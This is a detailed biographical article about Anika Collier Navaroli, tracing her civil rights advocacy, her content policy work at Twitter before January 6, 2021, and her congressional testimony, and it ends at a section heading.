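# Anika Collier Navaroli: from media law and Twitter content policy to Columbia Journalism School

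## Education and early work in law, research and advocacy, to 2019

Anika Collier Navaroli is an American lawyer, journalist and researcher who works on the rules that govern speech on social media. She is an assistant professor at Columbia Journalism School in New York and directs its Craig Newmark Center for Journalism Ethics and Security, according to her faculty profile, *Anika Collier Navaroli*. She is best known for helping write and apply Twitter's rules on abuse and violence from 2019 to 2021, and for later testifying to Congress about the weeks before the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021.

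Content moderation means deciding which posts a platform removes, labels or leaves up, and both software and people make these decisions. Technology companies usually call the department that writes and enforces their rules on users' conduct "trust and safety". In *Anika Collier Navaroli ’12*, a UNC School of Law alumni interview, Navaroli distinguishes her specialty, content policy, from other policy jobs. Public policy staff deal with governments and advocacy groups, and product policy staff work with engineers on the safety of new features. Content policy staff write the public rules on matters such as harassment, hate speech and privacy, along with internal guidance on how moderators should interpret them. They also decide the borderline cases that no other moderator can settle. Navaroli calls this a powerful job and argues that it should not exist.

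### Degrees and thesis

Navaroli earned a bachelor's degree in journalism from the University of Florida and a JD from the University of North Carolina in 2012. She told UNC School of Law that she chose it for its early attention to media law and technology policy, and that she was already more interested in practical policy work than in litigation. She signed up for every First Amendment course she could find and worked as a research assistant for two professors and their centers, one on civil rights and the other on media law. She completed a master of science at Columbia Journalism School in 2013.

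Navaroli dates her sense that free speech and her own safety were at odds to an incident in Florida when she was in middle school. She told both UNC School of Law and Gupta (2023), in *After the Whistle Blows*, that a man in a pickup truck with a Confederate flag drove onto the sidewalk where she was walking with her mother and shouted racial slurs at them. By her account, the police said that no crime had occurred because neither she nor her mother was hurt, and that the First Amendment protected what the man had done.

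Her Columbia thesis, "The Revolution Will Be Tweeted," examined how constitutional principles had extended to social media. Two recent movements, Occupy Wall Street and the Arab Spring, prompted it. Occupy Wall Street brought protesters against economic inequality into American city squares in 2011, a few months after the Arab Spring uprisings began across North Africa and the Middle East. Participants in both used social media to spread their message. Navaroli recalls being "obsessed" with how the law would catch up and which policies would fill the gaps in the meantime.

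Under the First Amendment, the government ordinarily cannot punish a protester for a slogan shouted in a park, but a private company can delete the same slogan from its website. Much of what a protester may say online therefore depends on the company's own rules.

Companies commonly describe those rules as a balance between free expression and safety. A decade after the thesis, Navaroli told UNC School of Law that this "flat balancing act" is dangerous because it leaves out who holds power in the society where a rule takes effect. She would rather ask "Safety for whom? And free expression for whom?" The encounter with the pickup driver leads naturally to those questions, but they are harder to turn into rules. A policy that accounts for power may have to treat speakers differently, while First Amendment doctrine mostly requires the government to stay neutral between viewpoints.

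She has also said that the thesis concerned "an entire field that hadn't yet been created." That is too strong if she meant trust and safety. In *Anika Collier Navaroli*, a December 2023 interview with Stanford's Center on Philanthropy and Civil Society (Stanford PACS), she mentions an executive who had run Twitter's trust and safety department for 13 years, so the department existed by 2010 at the latest. She also makes the narrower, more plausible claim that she could not find a job combining media, technology, speech and civil rights when she graduated.

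### Law firms and Data & Society

So she went to work for law firms, first a small specialist practice and then a large corporate one. She did not practice law there but handled communications, public relations, marketing and business development. Navaroli says that none of her jobs has required a law degree or admission to the bar, though employers treated the degree as a preference or a plus, and that she has used her legal education almost every day. This history fits her description of herself as "a trained lawyer and journalist" in *Written Testimony of Anika Collier Navaroli*, given to a House committee (Navaroli, 2023).

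Navaroli got into policy through a job advertisement. As she remembers it, a new think tank wanted someone to lead its work on civil rights and big data, as people then called the huge collections of records that companies and agencies were mining for patterns. She noticed a line saying that the right person "may have a master's or JD." *Project Coordinator* (2015), an advertisement published that February by Data & Society, a research institute in New York, contains almost exactly that sentence. This was very probably her job, though that is inferred from the match in wording and subject.

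Data & Society said its staff were researchers with weak ties to civil rights groups. It wanted the coordinator to build those ties by going to community events, organizing workshops, and carrying information between advocates and engineers. Technical knowledge was optional, and although the job offered "opportunities to conduct original research," research was not its main purpose. The institute also hoped for someone with at least five years of deep involvement with civil rights organizations, which Navaroli, who came from law firm marketing, may not have had.

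The initiative she joined was a partnership with the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of advocacy groups, and several technology policy organizations. According to Data & Society's *Data & Fairness*, its first conference, in October 2014, examined how newly available data might change established civil rights problems in areas such as housing, employment and finance. In 2015 the partners concentrated on policing. The police shooting of Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, in August 2014 had led to calls for officers to wear cameras. In a February 2015 primer, Data & Society warned that no research conclusively showed that cameras would reduce deaths. Its *Police Technology and Civil Rights Roundtable* (2015) describes a meeting in Washington that May, where about 20 technologists, advocates and police representatives discussed the cameras.

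A larger conference followed, with a set of short research primers for its participants. Caplan, Ajunwa and colleagues (2015), in *Data & Civil Rights*, described a billion-dollar FBI database that was to combine fingerprints, iris scans, voice data and facial recognition, when new laws were widening the conditions for collecting and sharing such data. Another *Data & Civil Rights* primer, by Brayne, Rosenblat and boyd (2015), covered predictive policing, which rests on the assumption that crime is not randomly distributed, so past data can forecast where it will happen and who will be involved.

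Neither primer lists Navaroli as an author. Data & Society's profile of her, *Anika Collier Navaroli*, lists no papers, but gives her research interests as technology law, the First Amendment, protest on social media, and intellectual property in freelance journalism. It also credits her with opening lines of communication between technologists and the civil rights community, which is close to the advertised job. Her part in the conference would be hard to trace. According to Data & Society's *A New Era of Policing and Justice* (2015), participants met under the Chatham House Rule, which forbids attributing remarks to the people who made them.

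In her current faculty profile, Columbia Journalism School says that during this period she "led research" on fairness and algorithmic bias, the tendency of some automated systems to treat one group worse than another. In its earlier announcement of her appointment, *Welcoming Anika Collier Navaroli, '13 M.S., as Full-Time Assistant Professor* (2025), the school made the more modest claim that she contributed to early discussions of bias in AI, which is easier to support.

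Navaroli discussed algorithmic bias on a San Francisco bar association panel, which Multani (2024) reported in *Standing at the Crossroads of Technology and Civil Rights*. She said she had pushed early conversations about the harmful and misleading qualities of facial recognition, and she gave two explanations for bias. The first is that technology "replicates the biases of its creators." The second is that segregation has shaped American life and the data collected from it, so a system built on that data can reproduce the pattern of segregation even if its engineers have no prejudice. A more diverse staff might help with the creators' biases but would not by itself repair the data. Multani's example of bias is the drugstore chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system flagged people of color as criminals.

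### Color of Change and the civil rights audit

In 2016 Navaroli moved from research to campaigning at Color of Change, a racial justice organization that began in 2005, after Hurricane Katrina, and works largely online. According to an article on its website, the organization turned to technology companies from about 2013, asking its members to sign petitions and join campaigns against Facebook, Airbnb and others. By September 2016 Navaroli was its senior campaign manager for media and economic justice. The program for the Brennan Center for Justice's *Policing and Accountability in the Digital Age* (2016), a conference at New York University, lists her under that title. She took part in a discussion there of how surveillance affects minority neighborhoods.

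Navaroli told Stanford PACS that her tasks at Color of Change included writing its technology policy framework. She also says that she created its "play book for accountability" and thought up many of its campaigns against technology companies. She did not describe the framework's contents in that interview, but the campaigns give some idea of the approach. Color of Change would mobilize its members against a company and press for a specific remedy, such as a civil rights audit, which it sought repeatedly.

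In such an audit, a company has someone examine whether its products and policies discriminate. In its guidance on racial equity audits, the shareholder advocacy group Majority Action argues that the auditor should consult civil rights groups, workers and customers of color about the risks they see and the discrimination they allege.

In its 2025 announcement, Columbia credited Navaroli with "conducting the first civil rights audit of a major tech platform" at Color of Change, and her current Columbia profile states that she "led" it. Columbia does not name the company in either text. The dates suggest Airbnb, the home rental service, whose audit took place in 2016. Facebook is the other candidate, but its audit ran for several years and ended with a third report in July 2020, according to Laura Murphy & Associates, the firm of the civil rights advocate who led that audit.

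The same advocate, Laura Murphy, carried out the Airbnb audit. Majority Action states that Airbnb commissioned her firm, and Shahani's NPR story, *Airbnb Agrees to Make Reforms After Allegations of Discrimination*, identifies Murphy as the report's author. One concern in the report was the booking page, which showed hosts a large photograph of the person asking to stay. Murphy argued that people often judge others on a photograph alone. Airbnb agreed to experiment with making the pictures less prominent but would not remove them.

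Color of Change "successfully advocated" for the audits at Airbnb and Facebook, according to The Markup's *Citing Markup Investigation, Civil Rights Group Demands Racial Equity Audit at Google* (2021). Columbia's claim therefore most likely means that Navaroli led or helped to lead the campaign that pressed Airbnb into an audit, and perhaps advised on it as an outside expert. That would be a substantial contribution, but Murphy conducted the audit itself. Navaroli can also have been at Color of Change for only part of the Airbnb affair, since she left Data & Society in the same year that the audit took place.

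The campaigns got results. Airbnb set up an anti-discrimination team and Facebook created the post of vice president for civil rights, The Markup reports. When Facebook published audit findings in June 2019, Rashad Robinson, the president of Color of Change, called the report a "victory" for Black Americans, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Color of Change's Bitter Feud With Facebook* (2019). By then, Facebook had restricted racial targeting in advertisements and removed posts meant to suppress Black votes. But Color of Change later objected that an evaluation of Airbnb's progress on civil rights had ignored the company's part in gentrifying neighborhoods.

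### Teaching in Harlem and the move to Twitter

In her last job before Twitter, Navaroli briefly taught high school in Harlem. She covered the basics of constitutional law and how current events related to legal precedent. Her students also practiced summarizing the facts, issue and reasoning of court decisions, and worked through logic games from the law school admission test.

Her dealings with Twitter had started earlier, around the 2016 presidential election, when she told the company that its hate speech policy "sucked" because it was not protecting Black people. Twitter's staff asked her what they should do about it, and she had no good answer. She did not know how the company worked internally or, as she put it to Stanford PACS, "what levers to pull." She eventually emailed, offering to come and help. She describes the job as following directly from that exchange, although she joined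 Twitter's trust and safety department in 2019, some three years after her criticism.

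## Content policy at Twitter, 2019 to 2021

Navaroli joined Twitter as a senior safety policy domain specialist and stayed for almost two years. Her fullest account of the job is in *Deposition of J. Smith* (2022), the testimony she gave under oath in May 2022 to the January 6 Select Committee, the House committee that investigated the attack on the Capitol. The committee called her "J. Smith" to protect her identity.

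Navaroli worked on content policy on Twitter's safety policy team, whose rules and internal guidance covered abuse, hateful conduct, violence, privacy, self-harm and sometimes misinformation. By 2020 she was the most senior expert in the team's US branch.

### How a post reached her desk

Twitter's first layer of moderation was mostly software, a script that searched for the most egregious content. Posts that users reported went to contract moderators, who worked for outside companies in many countries and reviewed queues of reports under time pressure. Moderators who could not decide on a post escalated it to a more senior team, usually Twitter Service, made up of full-time Twitter employees. If that team could not settle the case, or if the user was prominent, the case went to the safety policy team.

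Navaroli's team then wrote an assessment that identified the relevant rule, analyzed the post's wording and context, and recommended whether to find a violation and, if so, what penalty to apply. The penalty often depended on the account's strikes, which were recorded violations that counted towards heavier penalties and eventually permanent suspension. Twitter's internal tool did not total strikes, so staff scrolled through pages of notes and counted them by hand. Navaroli says this led to many mistakes.

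In her 2023 written testimony, Navaroli called her team the "final moderators." The team did the last detailed analysis, but she repeatedly told the January 6 Select Committee that the team made recommendations and others made decisions. Her manager could approve some of the less controversial recommendations. Del Harvey, the vice president of trust and safety, handled more sensitive cases, and anything involving Donald Trump's account had to go to Vijaya Gadde, the chief legal officer, and Jack Dorsey, the chief executive.

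Twitter did not require Dorsey's approval to act against many other heads of state. Trump's account was also the only one that Navaroli's team could not open in the internal tool, and she understood that trying would set off an alarm. She thought executives protected the account because it brought in users and money, and because they feared accusations of bias against Republicans.

### Disputes before the 2020 election

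In July 2019 Trump tweeted that a group of Democratic congresswomen, four women of color, should go back to the places they came from. The examples of anti-immigrant abuse in Twitter's policy included almost exactly that phrase. Safety policy therefore recommended a public interest interstitial, a notice that Twitter put over a public figure's rule-breaking post. The post stayed up because Twitter considered it to be in the public interest, but users could not like or share it in the ordinary way. (Twitter told the committee that they could still retweet it with a comment.)

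By Navaroli's account, Harvey replied, "Frankly, I am shocked at this recommendation," and wrote her own assessment finding no violation. Harvey argued that Trump might have meant that the women should learn about politics abroad and bring the lessons back to Congress. Navaroli called this absurd. The idea of returning did come from Trump, who had added that they could "come back and show us how it is done." But three of the four women were born in the United States, and the added words do little to make the rest less insulting.

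Navaroli later testified that Twitter had changed specific policies after incidents involving Trump. Truth or Fiction's *‘Twitter Files’ Hearing Further Exposes How It ‘Bent and Broke’ Rules* rated this "likely true," but based the rating on her testimony.

Twitter first put an interstitial on one of Trump's tweets in May 2020, when he wrote "when the looting starts, the shooting starts" during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. Navaroli remembered the violation as hateful conduct, but Twitter's notice to users cited the rule against glorifying violence, so she probably misremembered the policy.

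In January 2020, after the United States killed an Iranian general and Trump defended the killing on Twitter, management "literally instructed" Navaroli to make sure World War Three did not start on the platform. She cites this as an example of responsibility that no person or company should have.

Navaroli sometimes argued against removing posts. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Twitter was taking down calls to protest in person against lockdowns and mask rules. She objected that people had a right to assemble against their government and that restrictions on protest should be "content-neutral," a First Amendment principle she knew from her legal training. The argument lasted several weeks. She circulated an article by several American Civil Liberties Union branches that made the same case, and Twitter began to allow the posts without announcing the change.

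Navaroli also counts a drive to verify scholars' accounts among her proudest work at Twitter. Twitter used a check mark to show it had verified that a notable account belonged to the person it named.

### The coded incitement draft

The dispute that later brought Navaroli before Congress began with a presidential debate in which Trump told the Proud Boys, a far-right group, to "stand back and stand by." Representative Jamie Raskin dated the remark to September 29, 2020, in Tech Policy Press' *Questions for Silicon Valley Following Twitter Whistleblower Testimony*. Twitter staff feared that Trump would tweet something similar. Twitter was already revising its incitement rules, which might not have covered such a tweet, and its lawyers asked the safety policy team to fill the gap.

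A colleague led the drafting and Navaroli helped. They wrote most of the document in early November and called the policy "coded incitement to violence." It was meant for phrases that call for violence indirectly, such as "locked and loaded," "Civil War part 2" and "1776." Because people also use these phrases innocently, only the safety policy team could apply the draft, and its members had to read each phrase in context. They would leave up commentary and counterspeech, in which someone repeats a phrase to criticize it.

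Under the draft, a violation counted as an "abuse one-off", meaning Twitter could act on the tweet without giving the user a strike. Navaroli explained that Twitter had not published the policy, and her team did not want to penalize people for breaking a rule they did not know existed. Users could still lose a post under the unpublished rule, however. She said publishing the policy would have taken too long and that the team was preparing a public update to the incitement rules, which came out later in January.

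To find out how people were using the phrases, a colleague worked with Twitter Service on a simple bot that copied more than 500 matching tweets into a spreadsheet. The safety policy team normally reviewed perhaps five tweets a day, but now its members around the world went through the list, recording whether each tweet was a violation and why. Navaroli recalled that the vast majority were violations, although the reviewers cleared many and marked some as unsure.

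Navaroli took the spreadsheet to Harvey and asked to remove the violating tweets, warning that people were going to start shooting each other. Harvey asked what would happen if someone was "locked and loaded" at home for self-defense. Navaroli replied that she had seen no such use in the hundreds of tweets she had read. By Navaroli's account, Harvey still refused and offered no data of her own. Navaroli told the committee that the team routinely wrote exceptions into its guidance and could have done so in this case.

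The objection would have been a good one against automatically deleting every tweet that contained the phrase, but it is weaker against a draft that required a person to read the context. Even with context, some cases are unclear. In one tweet that committee staff read aloud from the spreadsheet, the user claimed to be "locked and loaded" but also promised that "we will fight and we will vote." That is not about defending a house, but it isn't clearly a plan to shoot anyone either. In another, the user asked "who's ready for the civil war" because the Proud Boys were standing by, which is much closer to what the draft was meant to catch.

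Harvey might have had a better argument about capacity, though nothing in Navaroli's account suggests that Harvey raised it. A team used to handling five difficult tweets a day could not have read every use of these phrases during an election, and contract moderators would have had less time and less training for the same judgments.

Navaroli also had a precedent in the detailed guidance she and several colleagues had written for the Black Lives Matter protests in the summer of 2020. It went down to how moderators should treat a call to destroy a CVS drugstore, and Harvey approved it. Navaroli suspected that politics explained the different decision in November, because many of the tweets came from Trump's supporters and Twitter feared accusations of bias. She presented this as her theory, and her evidence is mostly the contrast between the two decisions.

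Committee staff seem to have accepted much of her case. They concluded that Harvey "personally obstructed" the policy, according to a staff summary quoted in *Twitter VP Named For Enabling Incitement to Violence*, a flyingpenguin blog post hostile to Harvey.

### The November guidance

On November 5, two days after the election, Twitter issued internal guidance on post-election protests. Safety policy and several other teams contributed to the guidance, which treated some coded language as a "wish of harm," an existing category of violation. Examples included "The time for standing back and standing by is over. Let's roll." and the combination of "locked and loaded" with "You know what to do." Twitter dropped phrases such as "1776" and "revolution" from the guidance.

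The new guidance was narrower than the draft but harsher, because a user who broke it would receive a strike. Navaroli said that the nuance was gone and that her team did not know what to do with posts that did not match the few examples. She could not remember much enforcement under that part of the guidance. When she kept asking on Slack, the company's messaging service, her manager replied that Twitter did not have a coded incitement policy, "full stop."

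Twitter gave a different account of these weeks in a timeline that its lawyers prepared for the committee. The company said it had updated the coded incitement guidance on November 4 "to permit action" on some posts, and had introduced automated measures on November 10 to detect and escalate phrases such as "civil war" and "locked and loaded." Navaroli called the first entry inaccurate because Harvey and her manager had forbidden her to act under the draft. She said the second made no sense to her and that she knew of no such measures.

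The two accounts are compatible on the first point if Twitter's lawyers were describing what the draft would have permitted. The second point is harder to resolve, since another team could have run a system that Navaroli never saw. The spreadsheet supports her account of her own team's work, because the reviewers stopped marking tweets around November 5, although the bot kept collecting them until November 9. Both sides agree that Twitter kept the hashtag "civil war" out of its trending topics in December, and Navaroli believes she took part in that decision.

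On December 19 Trump tweeted, "Big protest in D.C. on January 6th. Be there, will be wild!" As Navaroli remembers it, Twitter found no violation in the tweet itself and left it up. She said the draft policy on coded incitement probably would not have covered it either. The replies alarmed her, because people wrote that they were locked and loaded for civil war and now had a date and a place. Ten days later she wrote to a senior colleague on the team that handled extremist groups. She said she had been "waving a red flag" about extreme violence and did not know what else to do.

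Part of the trouble was that nobody was clearly responsible for answering Navaroli. Twitter had dismissed its global head of site policy in the summer of 2020 and had not filled the position, which normally sat between her team and Harvey. Navaroli had worked under three managers in a year. The latest had no background in technology policy, she said, and Twitter had hired this manager to manage people rather than rules.

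### January 5 and 6

Safety policy staff in Europe and the United States met by video on January 5. Navaroli put coded incitement on the agenda again. *New video undercuts claim Twitter censored pro-Trump views before Jan. 6*, a news report based on a recording of the call, quotes her as saying she was "very concerned about what happens tomorrow." She added that for months Twitter had let people say they were ready to shoot and commit violence. The recording is strong evidence for her account because she gave the warning before anyone knew what would happen.

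A senior manager rejected a tougher approach. Navaroli recalled that the manager repeated Harvey's self-defense example and told the team not to take the posts down. Navaroli later wrote that one colleague asked whether someone would have to get shot first, and that another read out tweets that were then live. She also wrote that she "led" the meeting, but in the deposition she agreed that a European director had run it. She probably meant that she led the discussion of this issue.

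Navaroli asked who could make urgent decisions the next day. The European director would be available until she went to sleep. After that, staff were to ask a manager who, as Navaroli remembered, had been at Twitter for perhaps a month and had not yet been trained on the policies.

On the morning of January 6, Navaroli found that her manager had permanently suspended a user overnight for coded incitement. Until then, Twitter had supposedly had no policy against it, and even the draft policy would not have imposed a strike. Navaroli said the user had posted memes and satire, far milder than the tweets she had been trying to remove. She wrote to Twitter's lawyers, warning that leadership had left her team unprepared.

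Navaroli told the January 6 Select Committee that her manager instructed her and another senior colleague that afternoon to stop the insurrection and find a way to suspend Trump permanently. Another member of the team also told the committee about these instructions, according to *How the Twitter Files Undermine the J6 Report* (2023), an article in the conservative magazine The Federalist. Navaroli told her manager that she had predicted the violence and was now being asked to clean it up.

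Navaroli still needed a threshold for removing posts. The test case was a tweet that showed a fallen barricade, announced a breach at the Capitol and called on people to come to the spot. Her team had found no violation, and a member of the legal team had asked for another look. When her manager shrugged, Navaroli said she would make the decision herself and use the tweet as the threshold for removals.

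Navaroli and two colleagues turned the November draft into emergency guidance. They kept its penalty, which did not include a strike. Legal staff reviewed the guidance, and Navaroli believed Harvey did too. Twitter sent it to moderators worldwide less than two hours after she began. Her team also searched for tweets and forced users to delete them, which it normally did not do. Some had been up for months.

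In her 2023 statement Navaroli wrote that management found reasons not to approve the coded incitement policy and that it was "still not approved" on January 5. She likewise said in her deposition that Twitter "never officially approved" the full draft and never sent it to moderators. But she had also told the committee in 2022 that a weakened version went into the November guidance, and that Twitter used the policy on January 6, first in the odd overnight suspension and then in the emergency guidance. She left both points out of the 2023 statement. Her complaint is therefore better understood as being that Twitter delayed and weakened the policy, rather than that it never used it.

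It is much less certain that earlier approval would have changed what happened on January 6. In her deposition, Navaroli said she did not believe the attack would have happened without Twitter's decisions. Shortly afterwards she said she could not claim her team would have prevented it, only that there might have been less violence. The second claim is easier to defend because extremists also organized elsewhere. The January 6 Select Committee (2023) described users of the forum TheDonald.win discussing a gallows, sharing maps of the Capitol tunnels and comparing restraints.

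### Trump's suspension and her departure

Navaroli was wary of the order to find grounds for suspending Trump. She asked her manager "why and for what," since he was saying what he had always said. She still sketched an argument that his tweets no longer served the public interest once violence had begun, and a colleague took it to other meetings. That evening Twitter temporarily locked Trump's account and made him delete three tweets. Navaroli said this was the first time Twitter had forced him to delete a post. She did not know whether anyone had used her argument.

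After Trump returned to Twitter, he tweeted on January 8 that the "great American patriots" who had voted for him would not be treated unfairly. In a second tweet, he said he would not attend the inauguration. The safety policy team at first found no violation. The Federalist quotes a Slack message in which Navaroli wrote that she was "not seeing clear or coded incitement," and presents it as her final judgment. The message is consistent with the team's first assessment, but the team changed its recommendation later that day.

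Yoel Roth, who headed the neighboring site integrity team, had asked for a written assessment. A draft finding no violation reached Dorsey and Gadde without the team's knowledge. After talking to the legal team, Navaroli and her colleagues wrote another assessment, which recommended permanent suspension for glorification of violence. She said such reversals were common in difficult cases because a different rule or more context could change the result. Here the added context included the attack two days earlier and what people were still posting. Even so, the rules left enough room for judgment that the same tweets had produced opposite recommendations within hours.

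Harvey was skeptical. She said reasonable minds could differ and suggested letting Trump keep tweeting while Twitter waited to see what happened. Navaroli replied that Twitter had just tried that. She had seen replies to the inauguration tweet calling for another gathering on January 17, in the same language as before the attack, and she asked Harvey whether she wanted more blood on her hands. Harvey told her to find evidence. Navaroli said this was easy because the replies appeared directly under the tweet.

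Her written testimony continues, "Only then did they act." Before Twitter acted, however, Harvey held another meeting, the head of legal added material, and Dorsey asked for changes. Harvey had also copied the team's text into a new document. Navaroli never saw the final version, so she could not say how much of her reasoning remained. At 6:21 p.m. Harvey sent word that Twitter would suspend Trump permanently. Navaroli had already closed her computer for the day, expecting leadership to overrule her team again.

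Navaroli doubted that Twitter's ban on Trump would last. For most of her time at the company, she had worked on a plan to let suspended users return through restorative justice, a process in which people acknowledge the harm they caused. Twitter had largely abandoned the idea. Within about a month of Trump's suspension, she said, the board told staff to prioritize letting banned users return. The board did not mention Trump, but Navaroli found the timing suspicious.

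In February 2021 she wrote to an internal research team that was asking employees what part Twitter had played in January 6. She first checked that her answer would be anonymous, because she feared trouble if she described the earlier warnings openly. She also asked several times for a full review of the decisions made from January 6 to 8. She left the company in March.

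## Work at Twitch and testimony to Congress, 2021 to 2023

After Twitter, Navaroli worked at Twitch, a live video streaming service, and she was there when the January 6 Select Committee subpoenaed her. In her 2023 written testimony, she gave no title or dates for the Twitch job. She said her work at both companies had put her "in the middle of key events in history," but every event she then described took place at Twitter.

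### From "J. Smith" to a named witness

Navaroli gave her first deposition by video on May 9, 2022. The January 6 Select Committee used the name "J. Smith" for her, promised to remove her real name from the record, and kept its questions about her background vague. Former colleagues might still have recognized her, because she gave her exact job title and said she had a law degree and had spent almost two years in the role.

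Her lawyer told her she could say that she had spoken to Twitter's lawyers but not what they had discussed. This leaves a gap in her account, since those lawyers had asked for the policy on coded incitement.

The committee first used her testimony in public on July 12, when it played a recording with her voice disguised. Two other witnesses appeared in person that day, according to New England Public Media (2022). One had pleaded guilty to disorderly conduct in a restricted building, and the other was a former ally of the leader of the Oath Keepers, a far-right militia.

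The Washington Post named Navaroli on September 22. She also gave the committee a second deposition that year. On October 13 the committee showed video of her testimony, which ABC News covered separately in *Former Twitter employee Anika Collier Navaroli video testimony shown* (2022). The session was officially a business meeting, recorded as the January 6th Select Committee's *Business Meeting on the January 6th Investigation* (2022), though many people remember it as another hearing. The format allowed members to vote, and they voted to subpoena Trump.

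Navaroli's 2023 statement helps explain both her early anonymity and her decision to give it up. She wrote that "doxxing and harassment are real" (doxxing is publishing someone's address or other private details) and that people are scared to tell what they know. But she also thought nobody could find solutions without hearing from the people who had done the work. The 2022 subpoena compelled her to testify but did not require her to do so publicly under her own name.

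### The dispute over the final report

In its final report, published in December 2022, the January 6th Select Committee named Navaroli in a passage on Trump's tweet that the January 6 protest "will be wild" and cited her account of how people reacted. The committee called her the longest-tenured member of Twitter's "Trust and Safety Policy team," which must refer to a small group, since she had spent less than two years at the company.

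Navaroli complained that the report said too little about social media companies, and some of the committee's staff agreed. The passage on the "will be wild" tweet, for example, is about how Trump summoned a crowd and presents Navaroli as a witness to the effect of his words, though her main complaint was about what Twitter had left up. The committee staff's own summary had been much harder on the company, and on Harvey in particular.

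The committee had reason to focus on Trump, because a long account of Twitter's failures could have distracted from his responsibility. But the two subjects were hard to separate in Navaroli's evidence. The replies that alarmed her showed how Trump's supporters had understood him, and Twitter could have removed those replies.

The *January 6 Clearinghouse*, a document collection on the law and national security website Just Security, includes 54 statements on democracy and political violence that experts submitted to the committee. Jacob Glick, who had been a lead counsel for the investigation of extremism and social media, introduced 33 of them. Meghan Conroy, a former committee investigator, and Justin Hendrix of Tech Policy Press introduced the rest.

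### The laptop hearing

Republicans took control of the House in January 2023, and they had nearly the opposite complaint about Twitter. On February 8 the Oversight Committee questioned four former Twitter employees about a New York Post article published on October 14, 2020. The article drew on emails from a laptop that the paper said had belonged to Hunter Biden, the son of the Democratic presidential candidate. Twitter had blocked links to the article and locked the Post's account.

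Democrats invited Navaroli to the hearing, which Republicans had called. The transcript, the House Oversight Committee's *Protecting Speech from Government Interference and Social Media Bias, Part I* (2023), lists her as the "Minority Witness." The other witnesses were Vijaya Gadde, Twitter's former chief legal officer; James Baker, its former deputy general counsel; and Yoel Roth, who had become head of trust and safety after Harvey. Navaroli said at the start that she had played no part in the laptop decision.

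James Comer, the Republican chairman, argued that Twitter's staff had suppressed conservatives and that the government had used the company to restrict constitutionally protected speech. He relied heavily on the "Twitter Files," internal documents that Elon Musk gave to journalists after buying Twitter in October 2022.

The Republicans had good evidence for their criticism of Twitter's secrecy. They displayed internal labels such as "search blacklist" and "do not amplify" on the accounts of two conservative commentators. These labels limited how many people saw a user's posts, and Roth confirmed that Twitter did not tell users about them. Gadde had said in 2018 that Twitter did not "shadow ban," a common name for hiding someone's posts without telling them. She now explained that she had been using a narrower definition. Two examples can't show that Twitter treated conservatives worse than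 other users, but they show why an ordinary user might have felt misled by Gadde's denial.

The evidence that the government ordered Twitter to suppress the article was much weaker. Roth had met with the FBI several dozen times over several years, but he said the meetings were almost entirely about foreign interference and that the government had not told him the laptop story was fake or hacked. Gadde said that neither the Biden campaign nor the Democratic Party directed the decision.

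The FBI also sent Twitter lists of accounts that might have broken the company's rules, including some belonging to Americans. Roth thought this was a poor use of the bureau's time but denied that it was pressure. But Representative Kelly Armstrong cited a 2020 message in which Twitter's policy director described a "sustained effort" by the intelligence community to push the company.

Republicans also argued that the decision had changed the 2020 election. Comer said a survey had found that 70 percent of Biden voters would not have voted for Biden if they had known about the laptop. People are poor judges of what they would have done, and Twitter users could still discuss the story while the links were blocked.

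### How Gadde and Roth defended themselves

Gadde and Roth accepted that blocking the article had been a mistake. Gadde, who had given the final approval, said the article's images looked as if they might have come from hacking. Twitter had adopted a policy in 2018 to avoid becoming a "dumping ground" for hacked material, and she said the company had not understood how the policy would affect the press. Twitter changed the policy within 24 hours.

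The Post remained locked out for two weeks because Twitter did not apply new policies to old tweets. The paper could have deleted its tweets and posted them again, but it refused. Gadde said Twitter should have restored the account immediately.

At the time, Roth thought the article did not clearly break any rule. But Twitter had spent two years preparing for a repeat of 2016, when Russian hackers stole and leaked Democratic emails. He said the company erred because it was trying not to repeat its earlier mistake. When his supervisor told him of the decision, he did not disagree strongly enough to object.

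That supervisor was Harvey. About three weeks later, by Navaroli's account, Harvey refused to remove tweets about being "locked and loaded" for civil war. Within a month, Harvey had helped restrict a newspaper article and left up what Navaroli considered threats of violence. These decisions fit poorly with the view that Twitter's leaders always favored one party. They are easier to explain if the leaders were mainly trying to avoid whichever scandal worried them most that week, though the hearing did not establish that either.

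Roth also defended content moderation more generally, arguing that unrestricted speech can lead to less speech. Twitter's research had repeatedly found that a small number of abusive users drove many others away. Gadde stressed how difficult it was to apply one set of rules to hundreds of millions of accounts. Neither responded to Navaroli's account of the weeks before January 6, and nobody on the committee asked them to.

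### Navaroli's case and how it held up

Navaroli argued that Twitter had "bent and broke" its rules to protect dangerous speech. Her most specific example was Trump's July 2019 tweet telling four congresswomen to go back where they came from. Answering Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, one of the four, she confirmed that within a day or two of Harvey overruling the safety policy team, Twitter had removed "go back to where you came from" from its guidance as an example of abuse. She agreed that Twitter had changed its policy to potentially accommodate Trump. The timing is suspicious, but she offered no direct evidence of the motive.

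In her deposition, Navaroli had offered her own theory that executives might have been lenient because they feared accusations of bias. She now said that research done at Twitter supported the idea that such accusations made social media companies less willing to enforce their rules against conservatives. She didn't describe the research, so it is hard to know how much weight to give it.

Democrats also used her testimony to turn the charge of government interference against Trump. In September 2019 the model Chrissy Teigen insulted him in a vulgar tweet, and Navaroli testified that the White House had asked Twitter to remove it. Her team then had to count the insults in the tweet, because Twitter's policy at the time allowed up to three. Navaroli knew of the request only from her supervisors. If they were right, the Trump White House had done what Republicans were accusing Democrats of doing,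 although it had requested the removal rather than ordered it.

No Republican challenged her account of January 6. Jim Jordan asked her whether she knew who at Twitter held security clearances, and Paul Gosar asked the whole panel a few yes-or-no questions. Lauren Boebert blamed "you four sitting here" for election interference and thanked Musk for firing them, although Navaroli had left Twitter 19 months before Musk bought it. Anna Paulina Luna came closest to a rebuttal when she said Twitter had been in control of its content well before January 6. Navaroli would probably have agreed, since her complaint was that leadership had not used that control.

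Democrats asked the more revealing questions. Summer Lee asked whether the coded incitement policy could have saved lives if Twitter had adopted it earlier. "I can't speculate as to what might have happened," Navaroli replied, adding that she wished Twitter had acted. Her answer was closer to the more cautious of the two views she had given in her deposition.

Kweisi Mfume asked about two of her warnings together: her message to Twitter's lawyers on the morning of January 6, and her question two days later about whether management wanted more blood on its hands. She said she had written to the lawyers because she thought Twitter would be liable for what happened on January 6. They confirmed receiving the message. When Mfume asked what they did, she said, "Nothing." That answer makes sense if she meant the lawyers, but it can't be true of the second warning, because her own statement says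 Twitter suspended Trump later that day.

### Too much power in too few hands

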